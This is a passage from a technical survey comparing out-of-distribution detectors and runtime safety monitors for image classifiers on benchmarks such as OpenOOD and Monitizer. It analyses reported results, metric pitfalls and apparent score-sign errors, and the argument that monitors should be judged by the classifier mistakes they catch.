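ODIN's best-known CIFAR-10 result is a detection rate of 95.7% at 5% false alarms on patches from Tiny ImageNet. The ODIN paper defines its rates, describes the patches and gives the network's depth, training length and accuracy. It doesn't list the augmentation, but refers to the original DenseNet paper for the training setup. It also states that the settings were tuned on 1,000 images from the same OOD set, so the result isn't comparable with that of an untuned detector. The perturbation size is slightly unclear because the main text gives 0.0012 for this test's ROC curve and the appendix gives 0.0014. The paper doesn't state how many networks the 95.7% is based on or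 how much it would change with another seed.

The Gaussian monitor's MNIST result, a detection rate of 79.5% with a "FAR" of 7.5%, is incomplete on the first two facts. The meaning of "FAR" is uncertain, and Hashemi and colleagues name the watched layers but not the number of known digits. With that number, a reader could narrow the ordinary false alarm rate to two possible values.

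## Shared benchmark suites and what they hold fixed

A shared benchmark suite fixes some of the choices that papers otherwise make separately. OpenOOD fixes nearly every choice on CIFAR-10, while PyTorch-OOD is a code library that leaves most choices to its user. Two other suites come from researchers who study safety monitors. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, ran three monitors on 79 test sets, and Azeem and colleagues built the tool Monitizer.

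| Suite | Network | OOD images | Images for tuning | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD 1.5, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, trained three times | six other datasets | 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD | AUROC |
| PyTorch-OOD | user's choice | user's choice | user's choice | several |
| Ferreira and colleagues | LeNet, a small early design | distorted copies and other datasets | ID only | correlation between alarms and OOD images |
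| Monitizer | 15 supplied, or the user's own | distorted copies and other datasets | kinds of OOD image that the user picks | AUROC, or detection rates after tuning |

### OpenOOD from version 1 to version 1.5

Yang and colleagues built OpenOOD because some papers reported results only on datasets where their method did well, and researchers prepared the images in different ways. Some older tests had also become too easy, and a gain from 99.2% to 99.4% on such a test means little.

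Version 1 (2022) has nine benchmarks. Four of them hold out classes of a single dataset, four use a whole dataset as ID, and one looks for defects in industrial products. GTSRB is not among them. The whole-dataset tests for MNIST and CIFAR-10 use these OOD sets:

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST, Fashion-MNIST | textures, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, Places365 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, textures, Places365 |

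In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues moved the emphasis to larger photographs. The ID datasets are now CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. MNIST, previously an ID dataset, is now only a far-OOD set for the two CIFAR networks. Fashion-MNIST is no longer used at all, since SVHN replaced it as a far-OOD set for CIFAR-10. GTSRB is still absent. Zhang and colleagues also dropped the tests on held-out classes because they consider these tests too small to represent practical use.

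Some of the changes mean that results from the two versions cannot be compared. The far-OOD average for CIFAR-10 now covers different images. FPR95 means something different because version 1 treats ID images as positive and version 1.5 treats OOD images as positive. Version 1 reported results from a single training run, whereas version 1.5 reports the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

For CIFAR-10, OpenOOD version 1.5 trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with fixed settings. It sets aside 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for tuning, along with 1,000 Tiny ImageNet photographs from 20 classes that don't appear in the final test. An automatic search picks the detector settings with the best AUROC on these images. This is stricter than tuning ODIN on part of each test set, but one of the two near-OOD test sets also comes from Tiny ImageNet, so a detector can still adapt to that collection's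 style, though not to the particular classes in the test.

Zhang and colleagues also fixed a more serious flaw. Some methods train the network on additional OOD images, and in version 1 those images shared classes with the OOD test images, which turned the task into ordinary classification. The replacement set of OOD training images covers 597 ImageNet classes, none of which appears in the OOD test sets.

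### CIFAR-10 results in OpenOOD

The table gives the average AUROC over the near-OOD sets and over the far-OOD sets. The first eight detectors work on an already trained network, and the last two require special training.

| Detector | What it scores | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | highest softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Energy | logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator | 87.6% | 91.2% |
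| MaxLogit | largest raw output | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| ODIN | softmax with a temperature and a slightly altered image | 82.9% | 88.0% |
| Mahalanobis | distance to the nearest class mean, allowing for correlation | 84.2% | 89.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | the same distance, minus the distance to the mean of all classes | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| ViM | raw outputs, combined with how far a late layer's outputs leave their usual directions | 88.7% | 93.5% |
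| Nearest neighbour | distance to nearby training images in a late layer | 90.6% | 93.0% |
| LogitNorm | softmax, after training with raw outputs scaled to a fixed length | 92.3% | 96.7% |
| Outlier exposure | softmax, after training for an even spread of probabilities on extra OOD images | 94.8% | 96.0% |

ODIN scores about five points below plain softmax on near-OOD images, although it beat softmax on all three CIFAR-10 networks in its own paper. That paper used other networks, tuned ODIN on each OOD set and included the photographs with resizing artefacts, which OpenOOD leaves out. We can't tell from the table which difference matters most. ODIN's near-OOD result also varied more than most, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points across OpenOOD's three networks, compared with 0.25 for softmax.

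Outlier exposure's lead on near-OOD images may depend partly on image style. Its extra training images come from ImageNet, as do the Tiny ImageNet photographs in the near-OOD test. The classes differ, but the network was trained on many pictures from the same source labelled as unfamiliar. The other three methods that use extra images did no better on near-OOD images than several methods that don't, reaching between 88.7% and 91.0%.

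A detector's ranking on CIFAR-10 is a poor predictor of its ranking on larger images. The nearest-neighbour detector leads the first eight rows on near-OOD, but when the full ImageNet is the ID dataset it gets 71.1%, five points below softmax. ASH, a method that removes many of a late layer's weaker outputs, has the best far-OOD result on ImageNet, 95.7%, but gets only 78.5% on CIFAR-10.

### CIFAR-10 results from 2026

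PRISM, the multi-layer detector by Krumpl and colleagues, has an average AUROC of 94.5% on CIFAR-10, the highest of the 23 detectors they compared on OpenOOD's official network. The average includes two sets that are not part of OpenOOD, one of microscope images of tissue and one of industrial images, which they call extreme-OOD. Averaging their results within each group gives a different picture:

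| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Extreme-OOD | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0% | 90.7% | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.8% | 93.2% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| FeatNorm (size of one block's outputs) | 85.5% | 95.6% | 98.9% | 93.3% |
| PRISM | 89.2% | 95.1% | 99.2% | 94.5% |

PRISM ranks fifth on near-OOD, and FeatNorm beats it on far-OOD. PRISM averages 92.1% across the two official groups alone, and the nearest-neighbour detector averages 92.0%. PRISM's lead therefore shrinks from three points to 0.1, which is smaller than the variation in the nearest-neighbour result between training runs in version 1.5. The extreme-OOD sets show that some detectors miss images very unlike CIFAR-10, but these sets don't test whether detectors can recognise unfamiliar objects in photographs similar to CIFAR-10's.

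The graded box monitor of Yahiaoui and colleagues, also from 2026, reached 90.7% on near-OOD and 95.5% on far-OOD with its best choice of layers. Both figures are slightly above PRISM's, but the two papers may have used different trained ResNets. Strong recent results on this benchmark for detectors added to an already trained network are therefore about 91% on near-OOD and 95 to 96% on far-OOD. Neither new detector matches the LogitNorm results in the version 1.5 table, which require a network trained specifically for OOD detection.

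Even with the network fixed, a detector's code can greatly affect its results. Softmax gets almost the same AUROC in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison as in version 1.5, so the networks are probably the same or very similar. But Gram, a detector that looks for unusual correlations between a layer's outputs, gets 58.7% on near-OOD and 71.7% on far-OOD in version 1.5, and 83.7% and 93.8% in the newer comparison. The cause is unclear, but the 25-point difference on near-OOD is far larger than the gaps between the leading detectors.

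### PyTorch-OOD as a second implementation

PyTorch-OOD, which is not part of the official PyTorch project, supplies detectors, datasets and metrics that researchers can combine freely. A paper that used it must still state the network, images and settings, because naming the library doesn't identify them.

It is useful for comparison mainly because it independently implements many of the same detectors as OpenOOD. If a researcher runs Gram from both libraries on the same network and gets very different results, the difference must come from the code or the settings. Azeem and colleagues give the same reason for writing Monitizer, along with easier use and automatic tuning. They also say that OpenOOD does not support tuning, but the OpenOOD version 1.5 paper describes an automatic search for settings.

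### Seventy-nine test sets for three monitors

Ferreira and colleagues wanted tests closer to what a camera on a vehicle might encounter. They used GTSRB and CIFAR-10 as ID datasets and divided the OOD images into five categories:

- **Novel classes**, from another dataset.
- **Noise**, such as a slightly faulty sensor would add.
- **Anomalies**, such as black images, where a severe fault has destroyed the content.
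- **Distributional shifts**, such as snow, fog or a change in brightness.
- **Adversarial inputs**, which someone has altered slightly to mislead the network.

Three of the 79 test sets contain novel classes: Belgian traffic signs and CIFAR-10 for a network trained on GTSRB, and GTSRB for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the others are distorted copies, many at two strengths, such as light and heavy snow.

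Ferreira and colleagues tested three monitors, ALOOC, ODIN and the box monitor, on a LeNet with 128 neurons in its last hidden layer. ALOOC reconstructs each image with a second network trained only on the in-distribution classes, and flags the image if the reconstruction is poor. They chose all settings using only in-distribution images. For ODIN, they set the threshold at the lowest score of any training image.

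Their main metric was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 for random flagging and −1 if every verdict is wrong. With detection rate $D$, false alarm rate $F$, base rate $\pi$ and share of flagged images $q$, it equals

$$\text{MCC} = (D-F)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}$$

On the three novel-class tests, the three monitors' nine Matthews correlation coefficients (MCCs) ranged from 0.01 to 0.23. The monitors did better on some distortions, but none was reliable. On GTSRB, ALOOC had an MCC of 0.81 for heavy snow and −0.28 for heavy fog. A statistical test over all the test sets found no significant difference between the monitors.

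Ferreira and colleagues also measured how much the alarms interfere with classification when all images are familiar. The GTSRB classifier had an MCC of 0.96 on its own and at most 0.64 when a monitor could cancel its answers. On CIFAR-10, the best monitor lowered the classifier's MCC from 0.74 to 0.64. Monitoring took about 96% of the computing time per image, which was roughly 0.02 seconds for ODIN, 0.05 for the box monitor and 0.22 for ALOOC in the examples they timed.

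The finding that the monitors were little better than chance has some support, but the published error rates should be read with caution. All the distortion tests on CIFAR-10 should use the same undistorted images, so ODIN's false alarm rate should stay constant while its miss rate changes. Instead, the published miss rate is 81% for rotation, heavy snow, heavy fog and the adversarial attack, while the false alarm rates are 32%, 8%, 21% and 14% respectively.

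The precision values suggest that the calculation treated ID images as positive. On three CIFAR-10 distortions, the box monitor has a published recall and false positive rate of 100%, so its precision of 14% must equal the share of positive images. Ferreira and colleagues distorted the entire dataset and added far fewer clean images, so most images in the test should be OOD. With 10,000 clean test images and 60,000 distorted ones, the clean share is 14.3%.

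If accepting an image also counted as a positive verdict, the box monitor accepted every image in these tests. That would fit its unusual construction here, since Ferreira and colleagues reduced the neuron outputs to two coordinates before drawing the boxes, whereas Henzinger and colleagues limited each neuron's output separately. By the earlier bound, a two-dimensional box around 1,000 training images should flag at most about 0.4% of similar new ones. Swapping the positive and negative labels of both images and verdicts doesn't change the MCC, so values near zero would stay near zero, but the claim that the monitors raise too many false alarms is less secure.

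### What Monitizer supplies for each dataset

Monitizer is the only one of these suites that supports all four datasets as ID. Azeem and colleagues describe it as having 19 monitors, but their list has 20 names, including the box monitor and the Gaussian monitor. It has nine ID datasets and 15 trained networks, and can make distorted copies of any ID dataset automatically. The other OOD images vary a lot between datasets, according to Monitizer's *Benchmarks*, a part of its documentation:

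| ID dataset | Other OOD images supplied |
|---|---|
| MNIST | KMNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, textures, adversarial digits |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial clothing images only |
| CIFAR-10 | selected CIFAR-100 and GTSRB images, textures, adversarial photographs |
| GTSRB | selected CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, textures, adversarial signs |

Monitizer does not supply digits as an out-of-distribution set for Fashion-MNIST, so a researcher who wants to run that test has to add them. None of the supplied sets holds out classes of the in-distribution dataset, so Monitizer does not repeat the original tests of the box and Gaussian monitors.

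### Tuning for one kind of OOD image

A Monitizer user chooses one or more kinds of OOD image to detect and a minimum ID accuracy, which here means the share of familiar images that the monitor accepts. A minimum of 70% allows a false alarm rate of up to 30%. The tool then tries different settings at random, on a regular grid or by following the gradient, and measures the detection rate on images kept separate from the final test.

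For the MNIST monitors that Azeem and colleagues tuned to detect CIFAR-10 photographs under this 70% minimum, random search gave these results:

| Monitor | False alarm rate | CIFAR-10 flagged | KMNIST flagged | Noisy digits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 9.1% | 0% | 1% | 9.3% |
| Energy | 3.3% | 17% | 31% | 7.8% |
| ODIN | 16.9% | 2% | 15% | 19.1% |
| Gaussian | 28.9% | 99% | 91% | 28.6% |

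The Gaussian monitor has by far the highest detection rate, but it raises nearly nine times as many false alarms as the Energy detector. The other three raised far fewer false alarms than they were allowed. Flagging a random 30% of images would have met the same condition and caught more CIFAR-10 photographs than any of these three did. Azeem and colleagues take the result as a sign that each monitor needs proper optimisation. For monitors that output a score, calibrating the threshold on familiar images would at least equalise the false alarm rates.

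The results in the last column reflect the images more than the monitors. The Gaussian monitor flagged noisy digits no more often than clean ones, and the box monitor flagged them only slightly more often. Noise of this strength may have been too weak to make a digit unfamiliar.

The results changed when Azeem and colleagues tuned for KMNIST instead of CIFAR-10. The Gaussian monitor then did better than Energy on clean digits, KMNIST, clothing and inverted digits, but worse on noisy, blurred and rotated digits. It also did worse on Gaussian noise than before. They could not run the box monitor with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset because it needed too much memory.

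### Monitizer's AUROC table for MNIST

Monitizer can also compare monitors by AUROC without tuning them. Azeem and colleagues did this on a fully connected network trained on MNIST. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| OOD images | Softmax | Energy | MaxLogit | Nearest neighbour | Gaussian monitor | GradNorm | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 61 | 65 | 35 | 48 | 48 | 89 | 66 |
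| Contrast | 46 | 41 | 59 | 42 | 44 | 20 | 49 |
| Inversion | 56 | 21 | 79 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Rotation | 62 | 61 | 39 | 41 | 43 | 79 | 67 |
| KMNIST | 82 | 82 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 84 | 97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81 | 78 | 22 | 10 | 14 | 60 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78 | 75 | 25 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 100 |

GradNorm scores an image by the size of the network's gradients. Azeem and colleagues conclude that the monitors have little behaviour in common and that users should choose a monitor to suit the kind of OOD image they expect.

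Azeem and colleagues explain that the box monitor is missing because it has no single threshold. But a researcher who fixes the layers and clusters can still calculate an AUROC by scoring each image by how much the boxes would have to grow or shrink to put it on the edge of one.

### Signs of reversed scores

In the table, the Energy and MaxLogit results add up to 100 in every row. The appendix has 12 rows, and the two add up to 100 in 11 of them and to 99 in the other. This is very unlikely for two correctly implemented detectors, because their scores are nearly the same. For raw outputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

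$$\max_i x_i \;\le\; \log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{x_i} \;\le\; \max_i x_i + \log n$$

The left-hand term is the MaxLogit score and the middle term is the Energy score. With ten classes they differ by at most 2.3, and usually by much less when one raw output is far above the others. For the handbag with raw outputs of 5.0, 1.0 and 0.5, MaxLogit is 5.0 and Energy is 5.03. The two scores should therefore rank images in almost the same order and have almost the same AUROC, as they do in OpenOOD.

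Reversing the sign of a score reverses the order of every pair of images, so an AUROC of $A$ becomes $1-A$. The simplest explanation for the sums is that Monitizer used one of the two scores with the wrong sign.

The tuned results suggest that the error is in MaxLogit. A detector with detection rate $D$ at false alarm rate $F$ has at least that detection rate at every higher false alarm rate, so

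$$\text{AUROC} \ge D(1-F)$$

Tuned Energy flagged 31% of KMNIST characters at a 3.3% false alarm rate, which implies an AUROC of at least 30%. That rules out an AUROC of 18% but is consistent with 82%, so the Energy column seems to be the right way round, provided that both experiments used the same network.

The same check raises doubts about the Gaussian monitor. After tuning, it flagged 99% of CIFAR-10 photographs at a 28.9% false alarm rate, which implies an AUROC of at least 70%, but the table lists 6%. Tuning may explain part of this difference, because it can change settings other than the threshold. The nearest-neighbour monitor's AUROC of 2% on CIFAR-10 also looks suspicious, because it would mean that the monitor almost always scores photographs as more like digits than real digits are. A sign error would easily explain this, since Monitizer flags low scores and unusual images have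 high distances. These are inferences from the published results, and only the code can confirm them.

Reversing MaxLogit's sign would move it from joint 14th to joint 5th of the 19 monitors on KMNIST, and from 5th to joint 10th on inverted digits, if the other columns stayed the same. If the nearest-neighbour and Gaussian columns were also reversed, those two monitors would rise from joint last to joint first on inverted digits. Part of the apparent disagreement between monitors would then come from the software. GradNorm's results would still vary widely, because reversing its sign would not make both its 89% on noise and its 0% on inversion good results.

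Azeem and colleagues report a different problem with the Mahalanobis column, which is that its results depend on the hardware. The detector's AUROC on inverted digits is 100% on a GPU and 12% on a CPU, and on KMNIST it falls from 97% to 50%. A standard function for estimating the covariance matrix can enormously magnify the small numerical differences between the two processors, which are at most about one millionth. A comparison that includes this detector must therefore state the hardware.

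### Which comparisons are sound

OpenOOD 1.5 provides the most reliable comparison of two detectors on an already trained CIFAR-10 network, because it runs both on the same networks and images. The nearest-neighbour detector's lead of 2.6 points over softmax on near-OOD images is about ten times the standard deviation of either result, so it is probably real for this type of network. A comparison with LogitNorm or outlier exposure is also fair, but it measures the training method and the score together. For MNIST, researchers have to go back to version 1, which used a single training run, so they can't draw conclusions from small gaps.

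The MCC depends on the share of OOD images in a test, even at the same detection and false alarm rates. This share stays roughly the same across distortions of the same dataset in the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, so these tests are best for comparing one monitor's MCC across those distortions. The share varies much more between the novel-class tests. The published precisions imply that about 17% of the images were OOD in the test with Belgian signs, but about 80% when the box monitor and ALOOC were tested on GTSRB with CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD images.

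Monitizer can run the box and Gaussian monitors alongside softmax, Energy and nearest-neighbour detectors on one network, which otherwise takes a lot of work. The comparison is sound if the user sets every monitor to the same false alarm rate and checks whether a higher score means in-distribution or out-of-distribution for each one. Running Energy and MaxLogit together is a quick test of the software, and users can check a suspicious result against PyTorch-OOD.

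None of the suites includes a ready-made test for held-out classes of Fashion-MNIST or GTSRB. The public code and trained networks from Henzinger and colleagues remain the most direct starting point.

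## Whether flagging unfamiliar inputs catches the classifier's mistakes

Unfamiliar images matter mainly because a classifier is likely to label them wrongly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it discards, and that OOD detection is only a stand-in for this goal. They call the goal out-of-model-scope detection. The scope of a network $f$ is the set of inputs that it labels correctly,

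$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true label. A perfect monitor flags every input outside the scope and accepts the rest. Retraining the network changes its scope, and therefore also changes which images the monitor should flag. In an OOD test, those images stay the same for every network.

| Image given to a CIFAR-10 network | Network's label | Correct verdict in OOD detection | Correct verdict in out-of-model-scope detection |
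|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a dog | dog | accept | accept |
| Ordinary photograph of a dog | cat | accept | flag |
| Overexposed photograph of a dog | dog | flag, if distorted images count as OOD | accept |
| Traffic sign | truck | flag | flag |

The goals conflict in the two middle rows. A perfect OOD detector accepts the mislabelled dog and rejects the overexposed one, which the classifier labelled correctly.

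Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say exactly where OOD begins. When they brightened CIFAR-10's test images in three steps, a ResNet's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the images became OOD. They consider their own definition unambiguous because it only requires comparing the network's label with the true one. But they also ask whether one of their brightest images still shows a dog, and if that is unclear, it is also unclear whether the label "dog" is a mistake.

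### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

To test whether good OOD results can mislead about safety, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID datasets and paired each with nine OOD sets: three other datasets with new classes, three distortions and three adversarial attacks. They ran each pairing on a DenseNet and a ResNet, for a total of 54 tests. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could flag exactly those and count how many of the classifier's wrong predictions this caught.

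On the datasets with new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the wrong predictions in the median test. It did worse on distorted images and attacks, where it also discarded many correct predictions.

For new classes, simple arithmetic gives the share of mistakes caught. The detector catches every OOD image and misses every error on a familiar one. If $\pi$ is the base rate and $e$ the classifier's error rate on familiar images,

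$$\text{share of mistakes caught} = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)e}$$

The share depends only on the classifier's accuracy and the mix of images, so the 93% would change with either. For the ResNet with an error rate of 6.3%:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Mistakes caught by a perfect OOD detector |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

The argument is therefore stronger in practical use than in their experiments. When unfamiliar objects are rare, the classifier makes nearly all its mistakes on familiar ones, and OOD detection catches almost none of those mistakes.

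The ResNet correctly labelled 55.2% of images at the brightness used in the experiments. A perfect OOD detector would flag all 10,000 brightened images and so discard 5,520 correct labels.

### Whether OOD tests pick the wrong monitor

Guérin and colleagues also ran six real monitors on the 54 tests: the box monitor, Mahalanobis distance, softmax, Energy, and versions of the last two with ReAct, which clips unusually large outputs of a late layer. They compared each pair of monitors with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one beats the other consistently across many tests. The results differed depending on whether the goal was to detect wrong predictions or OOD images. The box monitor clearly had the highest detection rate for wrong predictions, but not for OOD images, and the benefit of ReAct was easier to see for wrong predictions.

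This is weaker evidence than the simulation because the box monitor ran without an adjustable threshold, while the other five used the threshold with the best F1 score. The change in ranking may therefore come partly from the thresholds.

A comparison at a fixed acceptance rate gives clearer support. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared softmax with GradNorm on ImageNet. Softmax's FPR95 was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when all ImageNet validation images counted as ID, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did. This is probably because softmax gives many misclassified images low scores. If a classifier gets 20% of familiar images wrong, a threshold that accepts 95% of all familiar images has to accept at least three quarters of the misclassified ones. It then also accepts many OOD images with similar scores.

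Guérin and colleagues' experiments also support leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes, as Henzinger and colleagues had done. In the 54 tests, this raised the average detection rate for wrong predictions from 75% to 77%, while average precision stayed at 68%. The ResNet had misclassified only 127 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, but such outliers can make a box much larger.

### When a correct answer may be luck

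Guérin and colleagues acknowledge that a network can't correctly classify an image from a class it wasn't trained on. When the unfamiliar inputs come from held-out classes, flagging them therefore differs from catching the classifier's mistakes only on misclassified images of known classes.

A correct label on a distorted image may be a lucky guess. Suppose a ten-class network recognises some images and guesses evenly among the classes for the rest. At the strongest brightness, an accuracy of 37.9% would mean that it recognised 31% of the images and guessed another 7% correctly, so nearly one correct label in five would be luck. At 80.4% accuracy, it would be about one in 37. Real networks don't guess evenly, but the example shows why a correct label is weaker evidence of recognition when accuracy is low. An out-of-model-scope test counts a flagged lucky guess as a false alarm, although a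 user would probably want the warning.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) makes the related argument that a detector should treat a distorted image as OOD and discard the prediction when the distortion makes the task ill-posed, even if the list of possible labels is unchanged. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) allows for this choice by defining the detection target as samples to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

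Others use the model's predictions to decide which images are OOD. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes one such criterion, by Averly and Chao, which treats new classes and distortions alike.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines "out-of-model-scope" differently from Guérin and colleagues. An input is in scope if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features on which its output has been shown to depend. If those features are absent, the system should discard the prediction. An input that the network gets right by luck would be out of scope under this definition but in scope under Guérin and colleagues', so results under the two definitions are not comparable.

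### Unseen neuron patterns as a sign of mistakes

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) measured mistakes directly, using only familiar images. It tested the activation-pattern monitor that Henzinger and colleagues later compared with theirs. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of correctly classified training images, and it accepts any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most $\gamma$ neurons.

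With three neurons and $\gamma = 1$, the stored pattern 001 also admits 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons and $\gamma = 2$, each stored pattern admits 820 others, so a larger $\gamma$ produces fewer alarms. Cheng and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by increasing it on validation images until an alarm was likely to mean that the classifier had also made a mistake.

On MNIST, they monitored the last hidden layer, which has 40 neurons. On GTSRB, they built a monitor only for the stop sign, and it covered the quarter of an 84-neuron layer with the most influence on the output. The counts in the table's last column are calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with totals of 10,000 images for MNIST and 240 for GTSRB.

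| Dataset | $\gamma$ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 82 of 119 |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 44 of 119 |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 19 of 119 |
| GTSRB | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 8 |
| GTSRB | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 7 |
| GTSRB | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 7 |
| GTSRB | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 6 |

The 4.58% is the share of all images that the monitor flagged. Since every image was familiar, it would be the false alarm rate in an OOD test. The 54.54% is the monitor's precision if the goal is to catch wrong predictions. Neither number is a detection rate. With $\gamma = 3$, the monitor flagged 11 images, six of them misclassified. The classifier made at least eight mistakes, since the monitor caught that many at its strictest setting. With $\gamma = 3$, it therefore caught at most three quarters of the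 mistakes, and its false alarm rate on correctly classified images was at least 2.2%.

The classifier's overall error rate on GTSRB was 3.27%, so about 3% of randomly flagged images would have been misclassified. The precision of 54.54% is almost 17 times as high, which is good evidence that the classifier makes mistakes more often on images with unseen patterns. But the exact value is very uncertain because it comes from six misclassified images out of 11 flagged. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 83% even if the images are independent, and several of the six could be frames of the same physical sign. Cheng and colleagues also used validation images to choose $\gamma$, so precision might be lower on new images.

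The MNIST results are based on more images and show that higher precision came with more missed mistakes. At $\gamma = 2$, almost a third of the alarms were for misclassified digits, compared with 1.19% of all digits, but the monitor missed 100 of the 119 mistakes. At $\gamma = 0$, it caught 69% of the mistakes and raised false alarms on about 7% of the correctly classified digits.

### The Gaussian and box monitors combined

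In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) combined the two monitors and adopted the new goal. They sort the neuron outputs of each class into clusters, as in the box monitor, and then fit a bell curve to each neuron's outputs within each cluster. To avoid being flagged, a new image needs enough "familiar" votes from the neurons in a nearby cluster.

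They ran the tests in Monitizer after removing OOD images that the network still classified correctly and adding a category of misclassified ID images. They set each threshold so that 90% of correctly classified ID images would pass unflagged. A monitor that flagged 10% of images at random would therefore catch about 10% in every category.

| Network and type of mistake | Combined monitor, three clusters | Original Gaussian monitor |
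|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: misclassified ID images | 21.7% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10: traffic signs from GTSRB | 39.0% | 19.0% |
| CIFAR-10: textures | 15.0% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100 images | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| GTSRB: misclassified ID images | 49.9% | 41.1% |
| GTSRB: CIFAR-10 photographs | 75.0% | 70.3% |
| GTSRB: Chinese traffic signs | 62.8% | 49.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the original monitor was about as good as chance at catching the network's mistakes on familiar images, and the combined monitor caught twice as many. Hashemi and colleagues report an improvement of at least 10% in every CIFAR-10 category, although the gain for changes in brightness was 8.8 percentage points.

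Some of the difference may come from the thresholds. Votes are whole numbers, so a monitor may have no threshold that flags exactly 10% of correct images and may flag fewer instead. That could explain why a third version, without clusters but on the same layer as the combined monitor, caught only 5.2% of misclassified CIFAR-10 images, well below chance. The paper doesn't report the monitors' actual false alarm rates on test images.

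A single multivariate bell curve per class, which uses the Mahalanobis distance, can also account for correlated neurons. This method caught 24.2% of misclassified CIFAR-10 images and beat the combined monitor in six of the 11 categories, but adding clusters made it worse.

A detection rate of 21.7% helps a user very little. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 familiar images correctly. The combined monitor would flag about 22 of the 100 mistakes and 90 of the correct answers. Accuracy on the remaining images would rise only from 90% to 91.2%.

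### Checking the picture or checking the network

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, co-authored by Guérin, treats flagging unfamiliar inputs and catching the classifier's mistakes as complementary goals. It reserves the term "OOD monitor" for checks on the input and reclassifies monitors that use neuron outputs or softmax values as out-of-model-scope monitors. By that rule, most of the detectors tested on the four datasets are out-of-model-scope monitors, and researchers should judge them by the mistakes they catch. The paper also adds a check on whether the system is operating under the conditions it was designed for, and disregards correct answers outside those conditions.

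The experiment used 2,212 synthetic images of runways, and the network made a mistake on 20.2% of them. The published results are shares of all images. Dividing them by the shares of wrong and correct predictions gives:

| Monitor | Wrong predictions flagged | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position and angle | 23% | 20% |
| Four picture properties, such as brightness | 20% | 19% |
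| Box monitor | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Only the box monitor flagged wrong predictions clearly more often than correct ones; the other two were barely better than random at finding mistakes. The paper interprets the nearly additive gains from the three monitors as a sign that they complement each other, but three monitors that flagged images at random would also produce nearly additive gains.

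The picture check did much better on damaged images. Under heavy artificial noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the check flagged every image, whether the prediction was wrong or correct. The box monitor flagged only 6% of the wrong predictions and 46% of the correct ones. It uses the network's outputs for each detected runway, so it presumably has nothing to flag when the network finds no runway. In heavy fog, the picture check flagged 96% of the wrong predictions and 94% of the correct ones, so it detected the fog but did not separate wrong predictions from correct ones. The paper considers flagging so many correct predictions acceptable because these conditions are rare.

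### Whether detectors measure unfamiliarity at all

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise the same detectors for the opposite reason. They want to know whether an image comes from a different distribution, and argue that training a classifier only on familiar classes does not optimise it for this task. A softmax score measures uncertainty about which known label to choose, and a distance score measures whether the image's features are unusual.

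In one demonstration, a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy. It was then given images of dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the two animals' features overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. It would still do poorly if judged on whether it flagged wrong predictions, because the classifier has no dog class and therefore misclassifies every dog.

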